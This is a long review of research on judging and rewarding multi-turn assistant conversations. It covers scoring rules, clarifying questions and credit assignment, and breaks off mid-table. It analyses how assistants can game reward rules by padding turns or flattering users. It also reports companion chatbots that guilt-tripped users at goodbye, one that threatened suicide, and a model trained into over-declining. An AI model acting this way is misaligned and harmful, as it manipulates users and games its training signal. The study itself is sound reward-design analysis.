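Developers rely on outside readers largely because users seldom rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for software developers in which people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. Inferring satisfaction from the sentiment of the user's next message could cover about 67% of conversations, because it needs only a second message from the user. A language model that reads the transcript can cover all of them.

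Many checks of such models compare them with other readers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two language models judged which of two dialogues was more satisfying, and paid annotators judged 175 of the same pairs. The models agreed with the annotators on 59% of ratings, while the annotators agreed with each other on 47%. This makes the models good stand-ins for a typical annotator but, as Chu and colleagues' readers demonstrate, doesn't show that they can infer the user's own judgment.

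Gong and colleagues report correlations of .96 to .99 between their judge's empathy scores and the average human scores for three assistants. These correlations are very high, but the five annotators could see the judge's scores while entering their own, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced them.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, including one that estimated user satisfaction. According to a commentary of the same title by Thoughtful Technologist, the team checked its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Human annotators agreed only weakly with each other on the quality of the interaction (kappa = .13), so their judgments are a poor standard for testing the classifier.

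Averages give some support for the classifier. The ChatGPT researchers, quoted in National Review, report that both the classifier and direct user feedback rated "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice, higher in quality. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) provides similar evidence from users' behaviour. Users came back 62.3% of the time after reports that a language model rated as high quality, and 54.7% after those it rated as low. Neither comparison tests whether the automated judge was right about a particular conversation.

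### Predicting what this user would say

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested how well outside judges could predict users' ratings. Ninety people planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant and rated 6,474 of its turns from 1 to 5. Language models that saw only the task and the conversation predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between .13 and .21.

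The researchers then gave the judge a summary of how the same user had rated turns in other kinds of tasks. A model wrote this summary by comparing the turns she had rated 3 with those she had rated 4, and the 4s with the 5s, to work out what she required of a good or an excellent reply. Finally, the researchers adjusted the judge's scores to match how she usually used the scale. The correlation rose to .36.

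Part of the gain came from knowing how a person scores, which has little to do with the quality of the reply. If one user gives almost everything a 5 and another gives almost everything a 3, a judge who knows this can predict their ratings fairly well without reading the replies. A much simpler method that reused the user's own ratings of similar past turns reached .33. But it was much worse at finding the turns that disappointed someone, so the summary did capture more than the user's scoring habits.

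These judges all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With GPT-5.4-mini and the same kind of summary, the correlation was .42 in a subset of 20 users. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) included stronger judges and used an easier task. Its 800 pairs of replies came from the logs of a Chinese assistant, where users had either chosen between two answers or asked the assistant to regenerate one. The judge had to identify the reply the user preferred.

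| Judge | Correct, reading only the conversation | Correct, with a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers, on average | 83% | not tested |
| Reward model trained on users' choices | 77% | 82% |
| 18 prompted language models | 55–65% | higher for 17 of 18 |

The profile included the user's age group, region and feedback habits. It helped mostly where the two replies differed in style. Without it, the prompted models averaged 54% on those pairs, barely better than guessing, while human readers scored 81%.

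Human readers correctly predicted most of the users' choices without seeing a profile, which is encouraging. The text must therefore contain more information about what users want than the prompted models extracted. But a choice between two replies is easier to predict than a grade. Human reviewers had also checked the pairs before the test, which may have removed some where the user's choice looked odd.

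### Results without users

The main rankings in *UXBench Pro* come from models rather than real users. Hong and colleagues gave seven assistants the same 1,000 cases, and a language model played the user for the rest of each conversation. Their trained reward model compared the assistants' single replies and then their complete conversations. The simulated user decided whether its problem was solved and when to leave.

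| Result | Value | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the turn and whole-conversation rankings | .82 | The reward model |
| Correlation between turn strength and resolution rate | .86 | The reward model and the simulated user |
| Correlation between resolution and abandonment rates | .11 | The simulated user |

The first result gives only limited support for judging turns instead of conversations. The same reward model produced both rankings, so any bias it has, such as one toward longer answers, would affect both and make them more alike. Also, with only seven assistants, a correlation of .82 is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

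The near-zero correlation between resolution and abandonment is even weaker evidence, because six of the seven assistants had abandonment rates between 1.6% and 2.2%, leaving little variation to explain. The seventh, Claude Opus 4.8, lost 4.7% of its simulated users despite an average resolution rate. It also ended two-thirds of its first replies with an offer to continue. Hong and colleagues caution that the link between such offers and early exits may partly reflect how the simulator decides to stop; a real user might ignore the offer.

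The idea behind the result is sensible, since an assistant can solve many people's problems and still drive others away. In this simulation, abandonment was associated with bad conversations. Abandoned conversations won only 17% of the reward model's comparisons, against 48% when neither conversation was abandoned. Nobody has shown from these data how often real users would have left.

Wang and colleagues' ranking of newer assistants has a related limitation, because no user rated the new replies. They placed each assistant's reply into a real past conversation and had their judge predict how the original user would have rated it.

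### What a reader can replace

A weak judge can still be useful for comparing assistants on average. If a judge's scores correlate at $r$ with users' ratings, and its mistakes don't favour either assistant, it needs roughly $1/r^2$ times as many conversations as users' ratings would to detect the same difference. At $r=.36$, that is about eight times as many. If users rate 2% of conversations and the judge scores them all, it has fifty times as many, so it can detect smaller differences than the ratings can. The judge also covers everyone's conversations, whereas the users who rate theirs are an unusual sample.

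This works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which assistant it is judging, and there is good reason to doubt that. Assistants differ consistently in style, and style is where the prompted models in *UXBench Pro* did worst. Gong and colleagues found that their judge overrated Claude's "florid empathic style" by 16 points on a 100-point scale compared with human annotators. Judging more conversations would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. A developer can check for this by collecting ratings from a few hundred users of each assistant and comparing the judge's errors across assistants.

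An outside reader's judgment of a single conversation is a poor substitute for the user's. In Chu and colleagues' study, even when three readers independently gave the same grade, it differed from the user's 38% of the time. A reader with the right expertise is still useful for other questions, such as whether a potter got good advice about her kiln.

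## What does each scoring rule teach an assistant to do?

Even if the right judge rates every turn, the developer must still combine the ratings into one number for training to raise. The assistant then learns whatever raises that number, which may not be what the developer intended.

### Guess or ask?

A man asks two assistants for a menu for his mother's birthday dinner and rates each reply from 1 to 5. The first assistant guesses what he wants and writes a full menu, which he likes (4). When he then mentions that half the guests are vegetarian, it replaces the beef with salmon (1). Its third menu is usable but dull (3). The second assistant begins by asking who is coming and what they eat. He finds this a little tiresome (2), but the menu that follows suits everyone (5).

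| Rule | Guess: 4, 1, 3 | Ask: 2, 5 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 4 | 2 | Guess |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | Guess |
| Sum after subtracting 3 from each rating | −1 | +1 | Ask |
| Mean | 2.67 | 3.5 | Ask |
| Last turn | 3 | 5 | Ask |
| Peak-end, with 3 as neutral | 2 | 5 | Ask |

The peak in the peak-end score is the rating farthest from 3, so it is the 1 in the first conversation and the 5 in the second.

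Ordinary training on single replies corresponds to the first row. The raw sum covers the whole conversation but still favours guessing, because the guessing assistant gets three points for an extra turn needed only because of its mistake. Subtracting 3 from each rating, so that a neutral turn adds nothing, corrects this zero-point problem and puts asking ahead. Heavy discounting can put guessing ahead again. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the adjusted totals are $1-2\gamma$ for guessing and $-1+2\gamma$ for asking, so asking scores higher only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

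The example assumes that the guess was wrong. Suppose instead that the first menu suits everyone with probability $p$, in which case the man rates it 5 and leaves. After subtracting 3, guessing scores $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average and asking scores 1, so guessing is better when $p$ is above two-thirds. For the mean, the threshold is about 36%. Both rules sensibly favour guessing when the guess is likely enough to be right.

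The raw sum, by contrast, favours guessing only when $p$ is below one-third, because a wrong guess leads to more turns and therefore more points. The first-turn rule always favours guessing. The last-turn and peak-end rules never do, because in this example neither penalises the tiresome question.

### What raises each score?

The predictions below come from arithmetic and appear to be untested on assistants trained on a raw sum, a mean, a last-turn score or a peak-end score. The user also partly controls when a conversation ends, although an assistant can influence this by asking a question, making an offer or leaving something out of an answer.

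When each turn is rated from 1 to 5, every extra turn raises the sum, since even a terrible reply adds a point. An assistant can easily exploit this by spreading one answer over several turns. A complete menu rated 5 scores 5, but a starter, a main course and a dessert in three separate replies, each rated 4, score 12. Subtracting 3 from each rating narrows the gap, but the complete menu still scores 2 and the three replies score 3. The developer would have to subtract more than 3.5 per turn for the complete menu to score higher. If most turns score below zero, as they might when someone is trying to fix a broken printer, the assistant gets a higher sum by ending the conversation quickly, whether or not the printer works.

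An extra turn raises the mean rating only if it is rated above the mean so far. After a first reply rated 5, a good answer to a follow-up question, rated 4, lowers the mean to 4.5. An assistant trained on the mean would do best to put everything into its first reply and discourage further questions. After a reply rated 1, however, it gains by continuing, because even a 2 raises the mean.

A last-turn score ignores everything before the end. If the assistant can't tell which turn will be the last, this matters less than it seems, because any turn might count. If it can tell, a compliment or a cheerful summary is a cheap way to finish well. (Flattery is a risk under any rule that uses users' approval.)

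The peak-end rule also rewards a pleasing close. After a failure, it can reward a useless extra turn if that turn is less bad, like the milder last half minute of the longer cold-water trial. A turn that repairs the mistake raises the score more, so the assistant still has a reason to fix mistakes. But the rule gives little weight to the middle of a conversation, so ratings of 5, 2, 2, 5 score the same as four 5s.

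An outcome measure might record whether all the guests could eat the meal. Both assistants pass, so training on this measure alone would not push either to change. The measure would also favour asking twenty tedious questions over asking one if the extra nineteen raised the chance of success by one percentage point. A developer who cares how the user was treated along the way has to add a penalty for time or annoyance.

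### What does an early answer cost?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied what happens when models answer before they have the information they need. They split the instructions for a task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One arithmetic problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later turns reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

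Across fifteen models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction caused little of the drop.

For mathematics and code, Laban and Hayashi also grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

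| First full answer | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| In the first 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| In the last 20% | 64.4 |

The other four tasks couldn't be analysed in this way, because the models nearly always answered in the first turn.

Laban and Hayashi suspect that a model fills in missing details with assumptions and then keeps relying on them after the user supplies the real ones. Consistent with this, even correct final programs were 27% longer after a piecemeal conversation than after a complete instruction, as if the model had kept adding to an old draft.

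The table may overstate the case for waiting. The researchers did not assign the models to answer early or late, so the conversations with early answers may have differed from those with late answers in other ways. The simulation also stopped as soon as an answer was correct. If the researchers measured progress against the number of turns that took place, any correct first answer came at the end of its conversation, and the last row is too high. Three of the fifteen models scored lower in the last fifth than in the fifth before it.

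The simulated user also kept supplying information whether or not the model asked for any. The experiment is therefore evidence about the harm of answering too soon, and weaker evidence about the benefit of asking a good question. Real users who get no menu in the first turn may leave.

### Training on the final answer alone

Training on the final result might remove the early guesses that do so much harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They trained it on whole conversations in which the instructions arrived in pieces, and rewarded it only if its last answer was correct. In other versions, some conversations left out a necessary piece, and in those they rewarded the model for declining to answer.

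| Training | Accuracy kept when instructions arrive in pieces | Declines to answer when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% of conversations reward declining | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 50% of conversations reward declining | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model somewhat better at piecemeal tasks, but less likely to respond that it lacked information. Li and colleagues argue that such a reward encourages a full attempt at every turn, because only an attempt can be rewarded. That doesn't quite fit their own reward, which checks only the last answer and gives nothing for an early guess. A simpler explanation is that every problem in this version of the training could be solved by the end, so declining to answer was never rewarded.

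The last row is the clearest example of a model learning to do what it was rewarded for. When half the conversations rewarded declining to answer, the model declined so often that it lost most of its ability to solve the problems. These effects were observed, but only in one small model, and declining to answer is not the same as asking for the missing information.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

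A developer can still judge single replies but wait to see how the conversation continues after each one. Zhang and colleagues proposed judging a clarifying question after one further exchange. They tested the idea on short factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways. Each accepted answer stood for one simulated user, and a reply's score was the share of these users who ended up with the answer they expected.

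Suppose three people ask who won the football final, and one of them means American football. A direct answer can satisfy at most two of the three. Asking "Which kind of football?" can satisfy all three if the assistant then knows the answers. If both replies satisfy the same number of people, the direct answer is ranked higher, so a needless question never outranks it.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preferences based on these scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on the choices of an ordinary reward model, which ranked the same clarifying questions without seeing what came next. They measured F1, which combines the share of users' expected answers that the system found with the share of its answers that were right. Lookahead raised F1 by about 4 to 6 points, to between 33 and 37 out of 100.

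All the models in that comparison asked a question every time, so the gain came from asking better questions. Learning when to ask was harder. When it could either ask or answer, the version based on Llama 2 agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It did better at recognizing when a question was clear and its own direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%). A model that asks when it is uncertain won't always ask when a person would find the question ambiguous, and that may be reasonable.

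Wu and colleagues look further ahead. Their reward for the reply $m_j$ is the average score of the conversations that might follow it:

$$\text{lookahead}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{history},\, m_j,\, \text{future turns})\big].$$

$R^*$ is the conversation reward described earlier, which combines task success and engagement with a penalty for length. A user simulator continues the conversation several times for up to $w$ turns, and the reply's reward is the average of the resulting scores. Setting $w=0$ means judging the reply without simulating any further turns.

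A request for a function that splits a text file into words illustrates the difference. One reply supplies code straight away, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, unasked. Another reply asks what the user needs. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. A check of the task result gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With two or three turns of lookahead, the question scores much higher. This is the same pattern as in the birthday menu example, but in a real system, though the researchers chose the request to confirm that their rewards worked as intended.

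Looking ahead doesn't correct a bad rule for scoring the finished conversation. If the developer uses the raw sum of ratings, lookahead still gives the guessed menu 8 and the question 7, as before. Wu and colleagues' method depends heavily on its penalty for length and its check on the final result.

On simulated tasks, the trained assistant did 18.5% better on average than the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. The absolute gains were smaller because the scores started low. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the similarity of documents to a reference text rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The conversations also contained about 13% less text. When Wu and colleagues compared rewards on the document task, every version with lookahead beat the versions that judged only the immediate reply. This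 is good evidence that the lookahead itself helped, because one of the immediate-reply versions used the same mixture of task success, engagement and length.

The method also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test of questions about a text, the original model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and answered 90% of the clear ones directly. After training, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly.

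In a study of 201 crowdworkers writing blog posts, stories and personal statements, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and the work took 10.4% less time. Ratings of the trained model rose in the later turns, while those of the untrained model fell. A few workers complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. But the study required at least eight turns, so it couldn't measure how many people would have left when they got a question instead of an answer.

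### Asking almost every time

The strongest results for clarifying questions come from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article." A simulated user knew the missing details and revealed one only when the assistant asked about it.

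Seven existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Larger models were not consistently better, so these results don't suggest that size alone would solve the problem. Stronger models now exist, so current assistants may ask more often.

To train a model to ask, the researchers first mapped out possible questions and the simulated user's replies to them. Each question then earned

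$$R=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k-\lambda L_k\big)}_{\text{lookahead}}+\underbrace{\alpha\min(n,\,n_{\max})}_{\text{immediate gain}}.$$

The first part averages over $K$ possible continuations. $F_k$ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions, and $L_k$ is the number of further turns. The second part rewards the question for the $n$ new details it elicits, up to a limit. $\lambda$ is the penalty for each turn, like the 3 subtracted from each rating in the menu example. A question that elicits no new details gets no immediate reward and lowers the average lookahead value at that point by $\lambda$.

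The table shows how often versions of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked before answering.

| Version | Purpose missing | Purpose and details missing | Request complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with the reward above | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

A prompt made the model ask questions more often, but it asked about complete requests as often as vague ones. Training taught it to distinguish the two. Most of the increase came from imitating good conversations, which the researchers had selected with the same reward. Reinforcement learning added a few points.

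Without the lookahead part, the model learned almost as many details per turn, but the coverage score of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with no clear purpose and from 0.67 to 0.60 on the vaguest ones. It seems to have asked questions that drew out details immediately but were less useful for the final answer.

These figures are probably the best case, because the simulated user always cooperated. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. On ambiguous questions from a different dataset, the trained model asked for clarification only 16% of the time, up from 1%. The right penalty for each turn also depends on the user, since someone planning a wedding may welcome more questions than someone looking for a lunch recipe.

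### What happens when the user says goodbye?

Rules that give weight to endings raise a different concern, because the assistant can tell from a goodbye that the conversation is ending. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some of those datasets. They then examined how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond to farewells.

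The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, say goodbye and record the reply, 200 times for each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies typically complained that the user was leaving too soon or promised one more piece of news. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

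De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, to which the companion gave a randomly assigned reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Four more forceful replies, including a pretend grab of the arm, produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

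Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised news, and anger explained some of the other effects. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

A reward that counts messages, or adds up ratings that are always positive, would favour these manipulative replies. A last-turn or peak-end score would probably favour the polite farewell, since the manipulative ones also made people in a further experiment more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. So the behaviour of the five apps looks more like what the sum rule would reward, which is longer conversations, than what the peak-end rule would reward, which is a pleasing close. This resemblance doesn't identify the cause, because De Freitas and colleagues did not examine how the chatbots had been trained or instructed,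 though they point to the companies' interest in keeping users.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe similar behaviour in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can't show how common this is, since it had few participants and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their experiences. The chats also can't show whether the companions learned this behaviour from a reward, from instructions written by the company or from the romantic fiction in their training data.

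## How can one verdict on a conversation train its individual turns?

The scoring rules in the menu example all require a rating for every turn. But often a developer has only one verdict on the whole conversation, because the user rated it at the end or a reader compared two transcripts. The potter's four stars, for instance, cover five replies, including one that was wrong about the kiln and another that was no help. Training raises or lowers the probability of particular replies, so the developer needs a way to turn the four stars into credit or blame for each reply.

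### The same credit for every reply

The easiest way is to give every reply the same credit. In GRPO, a common training method, this credit depends on how far the conversation's score is above the average for a group of conversations with the same opening. If the average is 3.5 stars, all five replies to the potter get +0.5, including the one about the kiln. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing the emotions of simulated users, points out that some replies in a conversation may help the user while others make things worse, and the final score doesn't show which replies helped.

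Over many conversations, this credit is right on average. If long, useless explanations tend to lower star ratings, they will appear more often in below-average conversations, and their average credit will be negative. But averaging out the errors takes a lot of data. Suppose a score is the sum of $T$ unrelated contributions, one per turn, that all vary equally. When a developer uses whole scores to compare two possible replies at one turn, the other turns only add noise. She needs about $T$ times as many conversations as she would if she could see that turn's own contribution. This is five times as many for the tax form conversation, and eighty times as many for a half-hour conversation with eighty replies.

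This estimate assumes that each turn makes its own contribution, which may be false. For example, a judge might score the potter's feelings of −1, 2, 2, −4 and 3 by averaging the most intense one with the last. Turn 2 could then have been a 3 or a −3 without changing the verdict, because turn 4 was more intense. If turn 4 had gone smoothly, the difference between 3 and −3 might have mattered a great deal, so turn 2 has no fixed value to this judge.

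### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). A judge sees two finished conversations with the same opening and picks the better one. The method assumes only that the judge prefers one conversation to the other with some probability, and that this probability doesn't depend on which is shown first. The judge can weigh the turns in any way.

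The method values each reply by where it is likely to lead. Let $x$ be the history, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the assistant's current way of choosing replies and $\pi'$ the one it is competing against. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the value is

$$Q(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \pi') \mid x,y\big].$$

This is the chance that a conversation that has reached $x$ and received reply $y$, and then continues as usual, will beat one that $\pi'$ conducts from the start. Because the rival conversation need not pass through $x$, even the best reply in a hopeless situation gets a low value, although it may be well above the average for that situation.

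Suppose there is a 50% chance that a judge will prefer a particular lesson. The teacher starts lecturing a student who hates lectures, and the chance falls to 40%. The teacher then switches to a discussion, which raises it to 70%, and after a good closing exchange the judge prefers this lesson. In the simplest version of the calculation, each step's credit is the change in the chance of winning, so the credits are −10, +30 and +30 points. They add up to 50, the difference between the starting chance and the final 100%. The credits add up to the total change whichever judge is used. In practice, a second model learns to estimate these chances from the conversation so far.

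The update then favours replies with a high value while staying close to earlier versions of the assistant:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(x,y)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the drift penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. Lang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge on a Nash equilibrium, an assistant that no other assistant beats more than half the time once the drift penalty is included. They aim for this because a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score could then rank all three. The proof covers exact calculations, and the version for language models is an approximation.

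To test the method, the researchers had Google's Gemini write lessons in which the teacher doesn't know at first how the student likes to learn. In one, the teacher tells an anxious student, "Class discussions are a waste of time." They trained small language models to play both roles, then improved the teacher using Gemini's preferences between complete lessons. For comparison, they trained other teachers on preferences between two replies at each turn. They asked the judge of these replies to consider how each would affect the whole conversation.

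| Teacher trained on whole lessons | Wins against single-turn training, 770 million parameters | Wins against single-turn training, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| With a reward model for whole lessons | 55% | 82% |
| With the best version of MTPO | 72% | 93–95% |

The researchers also trained a teacher on pairs of replies after continuing the lesson from each reply to its end, so the judge could see what each had led to. With a different judge model, this teacher won 48.5% of lessons against the one whose judge had seen no continuation, and MTPO beat it 63% of the time. Lookahead had helped in the experiments by Zhang, Wu and their colleagues, but it didn't help here. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of where a reply leads go out of date as the teacher changes, and that comparing replies to the same history never shows whether the lesson should have reached that point. Both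 explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The car-dealer test measured how much performance MTPO loses by learning from preferences alone. A dealer trained directly on sale prices scored 58.4, and one trained with MTPO on preferences derived from those prices scored 58.6. A dealer trained with an ordinary reward model fitted to the same preferences scored 53.2.

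These results come from small models, and a language model, not people, supplied the preferences. In the table above, Gemini both supplied the training preferences and judged the final results, so the win rates measure how well the teachers learned to match Gemini's preferences. Human comparisons would also cost far more, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* notes that collecting preferences between long conversations is often impractical.

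### Splitting the score into parts

A star rating is easier to collect than a comparison, since the user has to hold only one conversation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, train a reward model to divide such a rating among the turns. If $R$ is the rating of the whole conversation and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's score for reply $a_t$ to history $s_t$, training minimizes

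$$L_{\text{whole}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

One conversation's rating reveals almost nothing about the scores of its individual turns, because a 4 could be 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 or 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. Using the same reward model for every conversation provides the missing information. If friendly questions appear often in highly rated conversations and rarely in poorly rated ones, giving them a higher score reduces the model's error.

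The data were 1,656 video calls between pairs of people, averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during the call. Since one rating is thin evidence about a half-hour conversation, Lee and colleagues added a guide from the video. A program classified the listener's facial expression, and the target $g_t$ was 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise. The full loss combines the two aims:

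$$L=\lambda L_{\text{whole}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_t-r(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

The reward model itself reads only text, so the camera is unnecessary once training is over.

Always guessing the average rating gave a squared error of 245. The best model trained only to split the rating among remarks reduced this to 172, but its scores for remarks that earned a positive facial expression and those that didn't differed by only 0.007. A model trained only on facial expressions separated them by 0.256, but its scores added up to a total far from the rating, with an error of 1,546. The combined model kept most of the reduction in error, at 177, and recovered some of the separation, at 0.063.

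The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model, and asked 300 crowdworkers which replies met various criteria.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the original call | 16% | 16% | 17% | 85% |
| Llama 2 before this training | 31% | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on the split rating only | 21% | 16% | 11% | 69% |
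| Trained on faces only | 23% | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained on both | 40% | 44% | 42% | 81% |

Splitting the rating without a guide made Llama 2 worse on every measure. The combination clearly improved on it in warmth and appeal, though each model was trained only once. The crowdworkers also judged single replies in a transcript, so their judgments didn't test whether a method meant to learn from verdicts on whole conversations produces better whole conversations. The first row also calls for caution because the crowdworkers' choices may partly reflect a taste for a chatbot's manner. They found the real people's replies slightly more sensible than those of Llama 2 before this training, but much less warm and appealing.

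### The problem with adding up

Requiring turn scores to add up to the overall rating also brings back the problem of length. Someone who neglects duration may give the same rating of 80 to a pleasant ten-minute call and a pleasant hour-long one. For the scores to sum to 80 in both, a friendly remark in the long call must get about a sixth as much as in the short one. A reward model can shrink its scores as the history grows, but it scores the first ten minutes before the call's length is known.

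### Letting a language model divide the credit

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the hand-built guide with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Given the transcript and the final rating, the model divides the rating among one speaker's remarks. Each share can be positive, negative or zero, but the shares must add up to the rating. In one version, the prompt also describes the listener's pitch, gaze, nods, smiles and other reactions. A small text-only reward model then learns to reproduce the shares.

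In one call, a speaker asks, "are you done with school? have you finished college?" The question got a neutral or slightly positive share based on the words alone, since it shows interest. Its share became clearly negative when the listener's reactions were included, possibly because the listener looked uncomfortable.

It is less clear from the human evaluations whether this beats the 2024 method. On the video-call data, crowdworkers would use the new model again for 20% or 21% of replies, depending on the version, compared with 23% for the older method and 16% for Llama 2. On emotional-support conversations, the version with listener reactions scored 40%, compared with 31% for the older method and 17% for Llama 2. But only 77% of its replies seemed sensible, compared with 92% for each of the others. The main gain is convenience, because nobody has to decide in advance how much a smile should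 count. However, the paper acknowledges that small changes to the prompt can considerably change each turn's share of the score.

The paper also reports that the squared error fell from 177 with the older method to about 24. This figure calls for caution because the language model had the rating when it divided it, but a reward model has no rating when it scores a new conversation. If the figure describes the reward model, as the paper's formula implies, text alone predicted about 90% of the variation in how people felt, which seems implausibly high.

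Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, make the parts add up exactly. They compare the probability of each reply under two language models. One stays fixed, and the other learns until the differences, added over the conversation, predict whether it succeeded. This gives turn $k$ a score $z_k$, which determines its share of the outcome $R$:

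$$r_k=w_kR,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{z_k/c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/c}}.$$

If three turns score 2, 1 and 0, with an outcome of 0.8 and $c=1$, their rewards are 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small $c$ gives almost all of the outcome to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large $c$ divides it almost equally. Each turn's share of the outcome can also be read as the probability that the turn was decisive.

No turn's share of the credit can be negative, so a harmful reply in a successful conversation still earns some reward. Training partly corrects for this by comparing the reply's reward with rewards at the same turn in other conversations. Wang, Chen and colleagues report better results than with equal credit in tutoring, writing and medical consultations, but they used simulated users and scored outcomes automatically. Their results don't show whether the method works with star ratings from people.

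Any such division also needs a rule for turns that depend on each other. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains agents for simulated negotiations and other social tasks, observes that a remark's quality is not strictly related to final success. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a menu written without a clarifying question would score 2, the question alone would score 0, and the two together score 5. The question adds 0 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so it gets 1.5. The menu gets 3.5. This seems like fair credit for the question, but only the conversation with both parts took place, so someone has to estimate the other scores.

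### A judge with a memory

The splitting methods allow a reply's score to depend on the history, but don't describe how a judge carries the past forward. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, by Early, Bewley and colleagues, does. It treats a sequence as a bag of steps with one label on the bag, and gives the judge a hidden state $h$ that changes at every step:

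$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the verdict, $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the action. The function $\delta$ updates the state, and a neural network learns both $\delta$ and $R$ from the verdicts alone. The formula is still a sum, but the steps no longer contribute to it independently.

A peak-end judge needs only two numbers in the hidden state, the most intense feeling so far and the latest one. The reward for each turn is then the change in what the verdict would be if the conversation ended there. For the potter's feelings, this gives:

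| Turn | Feeling | Peak so far | Verdict if it ended here | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
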